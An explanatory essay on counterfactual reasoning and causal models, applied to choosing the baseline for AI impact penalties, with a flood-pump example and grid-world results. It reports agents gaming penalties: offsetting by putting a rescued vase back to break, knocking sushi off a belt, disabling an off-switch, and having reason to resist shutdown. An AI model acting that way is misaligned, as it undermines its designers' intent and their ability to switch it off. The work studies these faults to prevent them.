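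The town could end up in the same argument. Suppose its engineers test the baseline of 0.20 by switching the AI off for a year, and damage occurs on only 10 per cent of days because the duty engineer keeps starting the pump by hand. A defender of the baseline can reply that the test used a different antecedent, "AI off and engineer on". Nobody can show that this reply is wrong unless the clause defined beforehand what switching the AI off involves.

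## Computing the answer from a causal model

In the interventionist theory of counterfactuals, we compute the answer from a structural causal model, which removes most of the need to search for the nearest world. We keep the noise terms from the actual case, set the antecedent variable to its supposed value and recompute the other variables. As long as no variable affects itself through a loop, there is exactly one solution, so "if X had been x, Y would have been y" is always either true or false.

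A causal model handles Nixon's button easily. The intervention replaces the equation for the button and leaves the equation for the wiring unchanged, so the missiles launch. Making a wire fail would require a second intervention, which the antecedent doesn't specify. Similarly, the AI's twin appears in the baseline only if the model has an equation under which the company would have deployed it.

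The theory therefore determines which world is nearest only after someone has chosen a model, and only for antecedents that set a variable to a definite value.

### The axioms

David Galles and Judea Pearl stated the theory's main axioms in 1998. For a single case with its noise terms fixed, Y(x) is the value Y would have if we set X to x, and Y(x, w) is the value it would have if we also set another variable, W, to w.

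- Effectiveness: X(x, w) = x. If we set X to x, then X has the value x, whatever else we set.
- Composition: if W(x) = w, then Y(x, w) = Y(x). Forcing a variable to take the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y. Suppose that, with X set to x, setting W to w would make Y equal y, and setting Y to y would make W equal w. Then Y equals y when we set X alone.

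Composition is useful to an auditor. If the duty engineer would have stayed at home had the AI been off, then switching the AI off leads to the same flood as switching it off and also keeping the engineer at home.

Nearest-world theories obey the first two axioms but not reversibility. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) gives a counterexample with three variables, adapted here to the flood pump. Two engineers, Ann and Ben, always travel together. The AI is on and both are at home. In the nearest world with the AI off, both are still at home, and in the next nearest, both are at the pump. So if the AI were off and Ann were at the pump, Ben would be there too, and if the AI were off and Ben were at the pump, Ann would be there too. Reversibility would then imply that both would be at the pump if the AI were off, but in the nearest such world they are at home.

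A causal model without loops can't produce this pattern. If Ann follows Ben, sending Ann to the pump does not bring Ben. If a dispatcher normally sends them both, ordering one there directly does not bring the other. The modeller has to specify who follows whom, whereas a similarity ordering can rank worlds where they are together above worlds where they are apart.

### How causal models relate to nearest worlds

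Halpern proved that every causal model without loops corresponds to a Lewis-style structure in which the same counterfactuals are true. In this structure, each assignment of values to the variables is a world, and the nearest world where X = x is the solution of the equations after an intervention sets X to x. The converse holds for structures in which we can order the variables so that setting a later one never changes an earlier one. So for antecedents that set variables to definite values, a causal model without loops is a compact way to write a similarity ordering.

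Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017) describes how this ordering redistributes probability. The probability of each world that the antecedent rules out moves to the worlds nearest to it, a procedure called imaging. This gives the same result as an intervention if worlds with the same history up to the change are equally near and share the incoming probability in proportion to what they already had. These two rules supply the tie-break and the weights that Lewis's criteria leave open. In the flood-pump model, stormy days with the AI on have a probability of 0.18. All of it moves to stormy days with the AI off, which already had 0.02, so damage has a probability of 0.20, the same as under an intervention. Conditioning also spreads that probability over dry days, so it gives only 0.048.

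The correspondence can fail when a model has loops. Halpern's example amounts to three pumps in a ring, where each pump runs exactly when the one before it is running and the one after it is idle. The model has exactly one solution under every intervention. Without intervention, all three pumps are idle. If someone starts one pump by hand, the next one runs and the third stays idle, so starting pump 1 makes pump 2 run, starting pump 2 makes pump 3 run, and starting pump 3 makes pump 1 run.

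No similarity ordering can give these answers. If pump 1 is running in a nearest world where at least one pump runs, then that world is also a nearest world where pump 1 runs, so pump 2 must be running there and pump 3 must be idle. But since pump 2 is running, it is also a nearest world where pump 2 runs, so pump 3 must be running. Starting from pump 2 or pump 3 leads to the same contradiction.

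Galles and Pearl offered a proof that causal models without loops fit Lewis's framework. Their argument would apply equally to the ring, which does not fit, so it must contain a mistake. Halpern says the mistake was to set aside an axiom as irrelevant because it contains "or", which their formal language lacks. None of the counterfactuals about the ring contains an "or", but the contradiction above still depends on supposing that pump 1, 2 or 3 runs.

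Jiji Zhang found two conditions under which a causal model obeys Lewis's principles, as far as its language can express them. As Halpern reports them, the first is that the equations must always have at least one solution. The second is that if setting X to x has a solution in which Y equals y, then setting both variables to those values must not add any solutions. These conditions are necessary for a matching similarity ordering but not sufficient, because the ring meets both and has no such ordering. *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models* (2023) adds the two missing conditions. The first requires the equations to have a single solution before any intervention. The second excludes rings by requiring that if setting A allows B, setting B allows C, and setting C allows A, then setting A allows C. The ring fails this test because starting pump 1 leaves pump 3 idle.

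Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that requires a model like the ring, and suggests that adding time often removes loops. For example, if a pump's speed and the water level affect each other, a designer can avoid the loop by giving each variable a separate value for each minute in the model. The level at 12:00 then affects the speed at 12:01, which affects the level at 12:02.

### Causal rules without interventions

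Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, keep nearest worlds but compute nearness from causal rules. Each state has a set of rules, C, and a set of facts, V. State S′ is at least as near to the actual state S as S″ is if

(C ∩ C″) ⊆ (C ∩ C′) and (V Δ V′) ⊆ (V Δ V″),

where Δ collects the facts on which two states differ. In words, S′ keeps every actual rule that S″ keeps, and changes no fact that S″ leaves alone. Lewis's "small miracle" becomes a minimal change to the rules.

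Their example is a video game in which pressing key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing a key, and the character is standing still. If the player pressed key 3, would the character jump? In one candidate state the rule still holds, so two facts change, the key press and the jump. In another the rule no longer holds, and only the key press changes. Neither state is nearer to the actual one, so it is true only that the character might jump. For it to be true that the character would jump, the antecedent must also include the rule.

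The flood pump gives a similar result. Suppose that the only rule is that a storm with the AI off brings damage, and that last night there was a storm, the AI was on and there was no damage. Three states with the AI off are tied for nearest:

- The rule holds and there is damage.
- The rule fails and there is no damage, as when the duty engineer starts the pump by hand.
- The rule holds and there was no storm.

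These match the three answers a sensible person might give about last night. An intervention on the AI selects the first, because it leaves the storm and the equation for damage unchanged. The 2025 proposal requires the clause to state both assumptions. Stating them doesn't reduce the vagueness, but it stops a designer from making them without noticing.

The proposal also accepts antecedents of any logical form, and Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues show that it can express Halpern's definition of an actual cause without mentioning interventions. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) defines causes in nearest-world structures, partly to allow backtracking, in which the antecedent comes about in the normal way because the past was different. Its definition agrees with Halpern's for structures that correspond to causal models.

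### Different models of the same facts

The interventionist theory gives definite answers relative to a model, but two modellers may disagree about the model. Halpern's example is a forest fire on a day when lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a lit match. Let L, MD and FF be 1 if there was lightning, a dropped match and a forest fire, and 0 otherwise. If either source is enough to start a fire, the equation is FF := max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is FF := min(L, MD). Both equations fit what happened, but without the match there would still have been a fire under the first and no fire under the second.

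We can test which of these equations is right by dropping a match into similar wood when there is no lightning. Past records may not help. Barbero and Sandu allow models in which an equation is known only for some combinations of causes. In one of their examples, an intervention produces a combination that is missing from both the data and the known part of the equation, so they enter a placeholder instead of a number. A town that has never turned its AI off in a storm has the same gap, and its baseline depends on the missing value.

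The choice of variables raises a different problem, because several choices can be accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues discuss the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, so "if his total cholesterol had been lower" leaves open which kind would have been lower. If they affect the heart differently, the supposition has no single result. "If the AI had sent fewer messages" has the same defect when some messages were warnings and others advertisements. Splitting the variable into warnings and advertisements solves the problem only if the "if" clause also specifies which messages to remove.

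### Which real actions count as interventions

Even with an agreed model, someone has to match its interventions to actions in the world. Jørgensen and colleagues turned the conversation between Sofia and Omar into a theorem about this step. They consider four rules that seem reasonable:

1. If an action produces exactly the probabilities that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
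2. No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model's causal diagram does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

For actions that change anything the model describes, only one interpretation satisfies all four rules. This interpretation, which Sofia was using, is circular because an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the predicted result. Every model that fits passive observations therefore passes every possible experiment, even if it reverses cause and effect.

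Escaping the circle requires giving up one of the rules. Jørgensen and colleagues study one option that drops the first rule and accepts only perfect interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. This would settle the town's argument. The engineers switched the AI off for a year, whatever the weather. Storms were as common as before, and damage still depended on them, so the action counts as do(AI = off) and nothing else. The model's defender can no longer claim that the engineers also intervened on the damage. Damage was only half as common as the model predicted, so the test refutes the model.

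This interpretation can also reject a good model. Suppose the engineers turn the AI off by cutting power to the whole building, which also makes the pump harder to start by hand. Cutting the power sets one variable but also disturbs the mechanism behind another, so the prediction may fail even though the model is right about switching off the AI alone. Jørgensen and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since such side effects are hard to rule out. A clause can avoid much of this problem by naming the physical act, such as opening a particular circuit breaker while the duty roster stays the same.

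### "If it had not done that"

Suppose the AI ran the pump at full speed in last night's storm, and could instead have run it at half speed or left it off. In such storms, the probability of damage is 0.4 at half speed and 1 with the pump off. The model doesn't define what the probability would have been if the AI had not run the pump at full speed, because an intervention has to replace the equation for speed with a definite value, and "not full" doesn't specify one. Pearl notes that structural models leave both do(X ≠ x) ("not full") and do(X = x₂ or X = x₃) ("half speed or off") undefined.

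Halpern and Pearl considered allowing causes of the form "A or B", but dropped the idea because they thought no such causes remain once all the relevant facts are known. Günther's *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* extends their theory to include such causes. Halpern and Pearl's reason for excluding them doesn't help with a baseline, because even if we know everything that happened last night, the clause doesn't specify which speed replaces full speed.

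Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, proposes testing every way of making the antecedent true. "If A or B, then C" is true if C holds after setting A, after setting B, and after setting both where that is possible. "If V had not been v" is true if the result holds for every other value of V. On this rule, if the pump had not run at full speed, the probability of damage would have been at least 0.4, because that is true of both alternatives. The rule gives no exact probability, because the two alternatives have different ones.

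One unwelcome consequence of the rule is that logically equivalent antecedents can give different answers. "If the AI had been off" is equivalent to "if the AI had been off with the engineer at the pump, or off with the engineer at home". Suppose the engineer would in fact have stayed at home. On the first wording, it is then true that there would have been damage. The second wording also requires damage with the engineer at the pump, so the claim is not true if he could have prevented it there. A lawyer who rewrites a clause to be more explicit could therefore change the baseline.

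The other consequence of this theory is that supposing something already true can change the answer, because the intervention detaches it from its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* gives Briggs's example of a captain who orders a soldier to execute a prisoner. The soldier fires and the prisoner dies. Setting the soldier to fire in the model cuts the link to the captain's order, so if the soldier had fired, the prisoner would have died even if the captain had not given the order. The soldier did fire, but it is false that the prisoner would have died without the order, because the soldier would not have fired. The rule that "if A, then C" and A together imply C therefore fails here, where C is itself a counterfactual.

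Pearl examines a different extension, which uses imaging to distribute probability among the alternatives. The result corresponds to a policy of observing the circumstances and then choosing among the permitted options in the same ratio as before. If the AI has used half speed in such storms nine times as often as it has left the pump off, the probability of damage is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.

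Pearl warns against relying on such figures. In his example, taxi drivers who are left to choose take 80 per cent of visitors to restaurant 1 and 10 per cent each to restaurants 2 and 3. After a terrible meal at restaurant 1, a visitor wonders where she would have ended up if she had told the driver to go anywhere else. Restaurants 2 and 3 have equal overall shares, so keeping their ratio gives each a probability of 0.5. Now suppose that one driver in ten always goes to restaurant 3, while the others go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. The overall shares are unchanged, but if restaurant 1 is forbidden, those other drivers all go to restaurant 2, so its probability is 0.9. The answer depends on the mix of drivers, which can't be worked out from the overall shares.

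Pearl gives the defender of structural models a more cautious reply, which is to report an interval between the results of the separate interventions. For the pump, this interval is 0.4 to 1. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2022) builds on Briggs's approach to assign probabilities to these counterfactuals. *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* (Lassiter) argues that complex antecedents raise a very general problem for interventionist theories. For a reward function, the simplest solution is to avoid disjunctive antecedents and either name the alternative action or give each alternative a probability.

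### What experiments leave open

Pearl distinguishes undefined quantities from unidentified ones. Ordinary interventions leave the effect of "not full speed" undefined, even if we know every equation. An unidentified quantity has a definite value in each complete model, but we can't tell from the available evidence which model is right. Single-case counterfactuals are often unidentified, even after unlimited experiments.

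Let X be a switch that is 0 or 1, and let U be a fair coin that lands 0 or 1. In model A, the outcome is Y := U, so the switch has no effect on it. In model B, the outcome is Y := X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, so flipping the switch always reverses the outcome.

| | Model A: Y := U | Model B: Y := X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
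| Probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of U, given X = 1 and Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y in that case if X had been 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under either model, an experimenter who sets X a million times will see Y behave like a fair coin, whichever value of X she chooses. But if X and Y were both 1 on a particular toss, model A implies that Y would still have been 1 had X been 0, while model B implies that Y would have been 0. To tell the models apart, she would have to see the same toss with the switch in both positions. Agreeing on which actions count as interventions doesn't help, because both models give the same prediction for each one.

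*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 1994) shows that we can still calculate an exact probability for the counterfactual if we have probabilities for the possible mechanisms. For example, someone who gives model B a probability of 0.3 should give 0.7 to the claim that Y would still have been 1. If we know only the probabilities of what people can observe, we can usually derive only bounds on the counterfactual's probability. Balke and Pearl apply their methods to studies in which patients choose their own treatment and to lawsuits over product safety.

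For the two models the bounds are 0 and 1, so experiments don't narrow the probability for a single case at all. Bounds can be tighter when the intervention changes the overall probability. Suppose random switching has shown that floods follow 25 of every 100 storms with the AI on and 50 of every 100 with it off, because the engineer sometimes steps in. Last night there was a storm, the AI was on and the streets stayed dry. How likely is it that they would have flooded with the AI off?

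Of every 100 storms, 75 leave the streets dry with the AI on and 25 flood them. With the AI off, 50 would flood them. All 50 could be among the 75 that leave the streets dry with the AI on. At least 25 must be, because only 25 storms flood the streets with the AI on. The probability that the AI prevented a flood last night is therefore between one third (25/75) and two thirds (50/75).

The same reasoning applies to the two treatments, which each leave 80 per cent of patients alive, compared with half of untreated patients. A trial shows only that between 0 and 20 per cent of all patients die under each treatment but would have lived without it. The model's figures of 0 per cent for Treatment 1 and 10 per cent for Treatment 2 are both in that range.

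If the pump's AI is rewarded for each flood it prevents, its total reward could thus be twice as large under one model as under another, although both fit every experiment. Repeating the experiment on more storms would make the figures of 25 and 50 more reliable, but would not bring the bounds together. Assuming that the AI never causes a flood that would not have happened without it would do so. All 25 storms that flood the streets with the AI on would then also flood them with it off, and the answer would be exactly one third. Engineers might find support for this assumption by inspecting the pump and its controls, but counting floods can't establish it.

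## Defining inaction for an impact penalty

To compute an impact penalty, a designer runs one supposition through a model of the world, namely that the agent did nothing. In the usual set-up, time passes in steps. At step t the world is in state s_t, the agent takes action a_t, and the world moves to state s_{t+1}. Victoria Krakovna and four colleagues at DeepMind, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward for the step as

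r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette, which earns a large reward, but will not break a vase to save a few steps.

Most of the trouble comes from s′. Several of the options use a no-op, the action defined as doing nothing for one time step.

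| Baseline | Baseline state at step t | Operation | Where its history leaves the actual one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked signal | Worlds where the start signal failed | Conditioning | Before the AI starts |
| Starting state | s_0 | None (a record of the past) | Its clock stops at the start |
| Inaction | The result of t no-ops from s_0 | Intervention on every action | At the agent's first action |
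| Stepwise inaction | The result of one no-op from s_{t−1} | Intervention on the latest action | At the agent's latest action |

### A start signal that might fail

Armstrong and Levinstein avoid defining an action that counts as doing nothing. They write X for the event that the start signal gets through the gas and ¬X for the event that the gas blocks it. They then compare the possible worlds with X to those with ¬X under one probability distribution. The chance of a block can be tiny, because a conditional probability does not depend on how probable its condition is. If the gas is really random, conditioning on a block gives the same result as intervening on the signal.

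Conditioning on the signal and intervening on it give different results if whatever blocks the signal also affects the rest of the world. Suppose lightning storms come on 10 per cent of days, and the gas blocks the signal nine times in a million during a storm and once in a million otherwise. Half of all blocks then happen in storms, so the probability of a storm is 0.5 given a block and about 0.1 given that the signal gets through. Intervening on the signal would leave it at 0.1 either way. If R is the largest gap in the probability of any listed fact, the storm alone sets R at 0.4. The AI could then raise the probability of a stock market crash by 0.39 without adding to its penalty.

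The operators' response to a block can distort the baseline just as much. Suppose the AI is certain to flood a valley once it is on, and that operators who find the signal blocked manage to restart the AI with probability 0.95. The valley floods with probability 1 given X and 0.95 given ¬X, so the penalty reflects a difference of only 0.05. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting other methods so that the AI ignores later attempts to start it. Adding "and nobody tries again" to the condition would not be enough, because it would select worlds in which something unusual kept the operators away.

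People may also react to a machine that stays silent. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box, so that nobody can see whether it is running. A chatbot in the same box sends a message if the AI does not, so a message is no longer evidence that the AI is on. The drawback is that the AI now minimises its penalty by imitating the chatbot perfectly.

The penalty can exempt a desired result so that the AI can still do useful work. For example, the AI's owners ask it for stock tips and announce that the advice was good if their fortune grows tenfold in a year. The penalty then compares worlds with the AI and this announcement to worlds where a random tip led to the same announcement. This comparison reintroduces the difference between conditioning and intervening, even if the gas is perfectly random.

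Suppose one year in five is a boom, and a random tip succeeds in 4 per cent of boom years and 0.25 per cent of other years. In 10,000 years without the AI, there are 80 announcements in the 2,000 boom years and 20 in the other 8,000, so the baseline probability of a boom given an announcement is 0.8. If the AI's tips succeed equally often in all years, that probability is 0.2 with the AI. The AI could then reduce its penalty by causing a boom.

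Another version of their example avoids this. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, a randomly drawn stock replaces its choice if the signal fails, and the owners announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. A randomly drawn stock has a one in a thousand chance of winning in any market, so in the baseline the announcement gives no information about the market.

### Where the histories part

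Later designs drop the wire and compare the state the agent produces with an earlier state, or with the state that would have followed if the agent had taken no-ops. An idle agent is not quite the same as an absent one because, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. For example, a town that has installed an AI to run its flood pump may have let its duty engineer go, even if the AI never sends a command.

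The starting-state baseline compares the present state of the world with its state when the agent began. It is not a counterfactual, because the world would have changed even without the agent. Because the baseline stays fixed, later changes caused by other people or the weather also count as deviations. The agent can reduce its penalty by preventing those changes, a fault known as interference.

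The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken a no-op at every step from the start. Changes that the agent has no part in happen in both the actual history and the baseline history, so they cancel out. The agent's own achievements happen only in the actual history, and the difference persists for the rest of the episode. An agent that is rewarded once for an achievement and then penalized for it at every later step gains by undoing it, which is called offsetting.

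The stepwise inaction baseline starts from the actual state just before the agent's latest action and replaces only that action with a no-op. The agent's earlier changes are therefore part of both the actual and the counterfactual history. The penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. In Lewis's terms, the switch to the no-op is the small miracle where the two histories diverge, and this baseline puts it as late as possible.

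The point of departure also affects what the designer has to compute. *Low impact agency* treats "what if the agent had never acted?" as a counterfactual question and "what if it does not act from now on?" as a causal one. If the two histories part now, the agent has seen nothing that happens after they part, so a forecast under an intervention is enough. But an agent using the inaction baseline a hundred steps into its task has already observed a hundred steps of events, such as changes in the weather, and the designer must decide whether the weather was the same in the hypothetical history.

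### The grid-world experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines in small simulated grid worlds in the late 2010s. The agent learned by trial and error, keeping a table of values for its actions in each state. They averaged each result over 20 random seeds, with 10,000 training episodes per run. The rate of random exploration fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at 0 for the rest. A perfect simulator supplied the outcome of every no-op, so the experiments show how an agent behaves when it is given the baseline, but not whether it could work the baseline out itself.

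They combined each baseline with three deviation measures:

- Unreachability is 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), where R is high if the agent can get from the actual state to the baseline state quickly and 0 if it can't get there at all.
- Relative reachability averages, over all states, how much harder each one is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline state.
- Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of reward functions, and averages how much the agent's ability to earn each reward has changed.

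The Sushi world tests for interference. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Its behaviour is scored from 0 (what the designers feared) to 1 (what they wanted). With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, since it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties both lowered the score to 0. The agent removed the dish because it could never restore the starting state once the diner had eaten the sushi. With the inaction or stepwise baseline, the agent scored close to 1 under every penalty, because the diner eats in those baselines too.

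Even with the starting-state baseline, the unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum of 1 and did not affect the agent's choices.

In the Vase world, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, several penalties lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. Reducing the penalty weight β does not help, because once the agent has its points, it can only do better by lowering the penalty, however small that is. No penalty had this effect with the stepwise baseline. None did with the starting-state baseline either, because the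 vase was intact at the start.

The fault in the inaction baseline may not show under some deviation measures. Some versions of the penalty counted only lost options and ignored how long it would take to reverse a change. They did not penalise taking the vase off the belt, because that is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset. All the versions that counted gains as well as losses led to offsetting, because they penalised the difference between a saved vase and a broken one.

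The test worlds made the faults easy to see. In the Sushi world, both routes to the goal are equally long, so even a very weak incentive decides between them. The results show the direction of the incentive but give little information about its strength. For each penalty, the team tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that did best on a measure of the designer's true wishes. A score of 0 after that tuning is strong evidence against a baseline, but a score near 1 is weaker evidence for one, because a designer who had such a measure would not need an impact penalty.

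Two further tests showed faults that had more to do with the deviation measure. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Unreachability failed with every baseline because pushing the box into a corner and pushing it somewhere safer were both irreversible, so both drew the maximum penalty. In the other, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off and has few options left, so staying on counted only as a gain, which these versions did not penalize.

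### Effects that arrive late

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses any effect that takes more than one step. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the new baseline starts from the actual state, with the vase already on the belt, so the vase breaks in both histories.

The standard repair is an inaction rollout, which extends two histories with no-ops. One starts with the agent's action, and the other contains only no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two at every later step, giving the comparison after k steps a weight of (1 − γ)γ^k, where γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, the first two comparisons have weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and all the later ones together have 0.81. If the vase breaks after two steps, the agent receives 81 per cent of the penalty for a broken vase when it puts the vase on the belt.

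But then the agent has no reason to take the vase off again, because it has already incurred the penalty. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a forum post under Krakovna's user name, illustrates this with a car. The car stands on a straight road, and the agent earns a reward for reaching the far end. Once the agent has accelerated, a no-op keeps the car moving at the same speed. Further along the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light.

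Suppose that hitting the pedestrian is a deviation of 10. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent then does nothing, so the agent receives a penalty of 10 even if it intends to brake. At the light, hitting the pedestrian has become the default, so driving on adds no further penalty. Braking would lose time and, if the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, would add another penalty of 10 for saving the pedestrian. The inaction baseline gets this case right because it uses a history in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive.

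The designer therefore sometimes wants offsetting. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again, because opening it was only a means, but an agent whose task is to save a vase should leave it saved. A rule based solely on where the histories diverge can't distinguish these cases. If they diverge at the start, the agent has a reason to undo both changes, and if they diverge at the last step, it has a reason to undo neither.

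*Low impact agency* considers a compromise in which the agent commits to a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing for that long. This gives the agent a reason to close the door within that time. It also does not try to reverse changes from years ago, which other people may since have built their plans on. However, the penalty does not count effects that appear after the last step.

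Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the reward. The agent would receive reward for every step the vase is intact, so breaking it would lose more reward than it avoided in penalty. If designers can't write such a reward, they could restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives reward. Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding the completed state. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other damage. Many tasks have no completed state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

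They suggest using a causal diagram of the task instead. The agent would have to leave in place whatever the goal causes, such as the vase's survival, but could undo its other effects. This would distinguish the door case from the vase case, but only if the task has a definite goal and someone supplies the diagram.

Rollouts have another defect. The agent stops acting in both histories, so neither includes what it will actually do next. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent jumps but can't prepare its landing in the rollout, so it is penalized for a fall it would have avoided. They recommend continuing the history with a policy other than inaction, such as the agent's current one.

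### What a machine does when it does nothing

In a grid world, a no-op leaves the agent on its square, but most machines have no such neutral action. For example, a driver who stops steering on a winding road soon crashes. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving this car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash in the inaction baseline would have spilled the coffee anyway.

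Some deviation measures make this worse. Suppose a measure gives the intact car a value of 100, the car with spilled coffee 99 and the wreck, which is the baseline, 0. If the penalty counts only losses compared with the baseline, careful driving and spilling coffee both incur no penalty. If it counts any difference, the penalty is 100 for careful driving, 99 for spilling the coffee and 0 for crashing. The penalty then favours crashing, and only the reward for the task gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

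The inaction baseline starts earlier, but this does not always avoid the crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. They regard finding safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem, which designers must solve before using impact penalties for such tasks. Krakovna and colleagues mention "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but an equivalent that works for every task is hard to define.

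In the flood pump example, a no-op can mean several things. Suppose the AI is running the pump at full speed during a storm, so the probability of damage is 0.25. In the baseline, the AI sends no more commands. As before, the duty engineer prevents damage in half of all storms.

| What happens when the AI sends no commands | Probability of damage | Reduction credited to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The pump keeps its last speed | 0.25 | 0 |
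| Operators restart the AI at once | 0.25 | 0 |
| The duty engineer takes over | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The pump stops and nobody comes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The motor's wiring determines whether the pump keeps its speed or stops, and neither is a better example of doing nothing. What happens next depends on whether an alarm sounds and who hears it. A simulator that models the water but not the staff gives one of the extreme answers, depending on the wiring.

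People's reactions to an agent's inactivity affect the baselines differently. The inaction baseline compares a working agent with one that has done nothing since the start, so everything people do in response to that inactivity counts as the agent's impact. In a stepwise comparison with rollouts, the agent stops acting in both histories, one step apart, so people's reactions mostly cancel out unless the agent's action has changed how they would react.

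### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Some of these baselines are outcomes a designer would want, such as a diner eating sushi, and others are disasters. In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi asked whether an impact measure should depend on whether its baseline is good or bad. If the default is that a pedestrian dies, the agent should depart from it, and if the default is good, the measure should penalize departing from it.

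Vika replied that the baseline describes "what happens by default", not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen would require people to supply information about each new environment, which impact measures are designed to avoid. On this view, if designers never deploy an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

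This reply works for an agent that was never deployed, but the stepwise baseline starts from a situation that the agent may have created. The pedestrian is in danger because the agent accelerated. A default that begins at the red light treats that acceleration as part of the background, so it also filters out effects that the agent caused.

adamShimi suggested comparing both options with the present state instead. The pedestrian is alive now, so killing her would be a larger change than braking. Another commenter, TurnTrout, answered that this gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. At present it is on and can stay on, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. TurnTrout also floated the idea of training a simpler policy to behave as a machine normally would and using that in place of the no-op. For the car, this policy might keep to the road. It would bring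 some idea of what ought to happen into the baseline, through the examples used to train it.

A small experiment shows a possible drawback of the purely descriptive reading. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid world based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, and its penalty averages the losses in Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) over a set of random reward functions. Q(s, a) is the value the agent can still obtain after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the no-op.

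When an empty vat stood in the agent's way, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8 to 99.5 per cent. In a version with a person trapped in the vat, an agent with no penalty freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but only because the shortest route led through the vat. With the penalty, the agent freed the person in 0.3 per cent of episodes. If the agent does nothing, the vat stays whole and the person stays inside, so the penalty discourages changing either outcome. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent by adding a separate reward for improving the person's position, which relies on a judgement about what ought to happen.

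Lindner and colleagues make a similar point about a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on how much more waste, by mass, the plant emits than it would if idle, the AI will prefer a process that emits a little poison to one that emits a lot of oxygen. The idle plant is a reasonable baseline, but it doesn't indicate which departures from it are bad.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes its baseline, a value against which to judge performance, from the inaction baseline in work on side effects, which is a reference point for measuring impact. It describes a related 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. In the car example, a human would keep driving, which is a far better default than leaving the wheel unattended, but a human must be ready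 to take over at every step.

### Baselines in recent designs

Designers still use the stepwise baseline. Tong and colleagues chose it for two familiar reasons. A starting-state baseline would penalise the agent for changes it did not cause, and an inaction baseline could penalise it many times for one act. Their experiment hardly tests the first reason, because nothing in its world changes unless the agent changes it. The vats do not move or decay, and the trapped person stays still.

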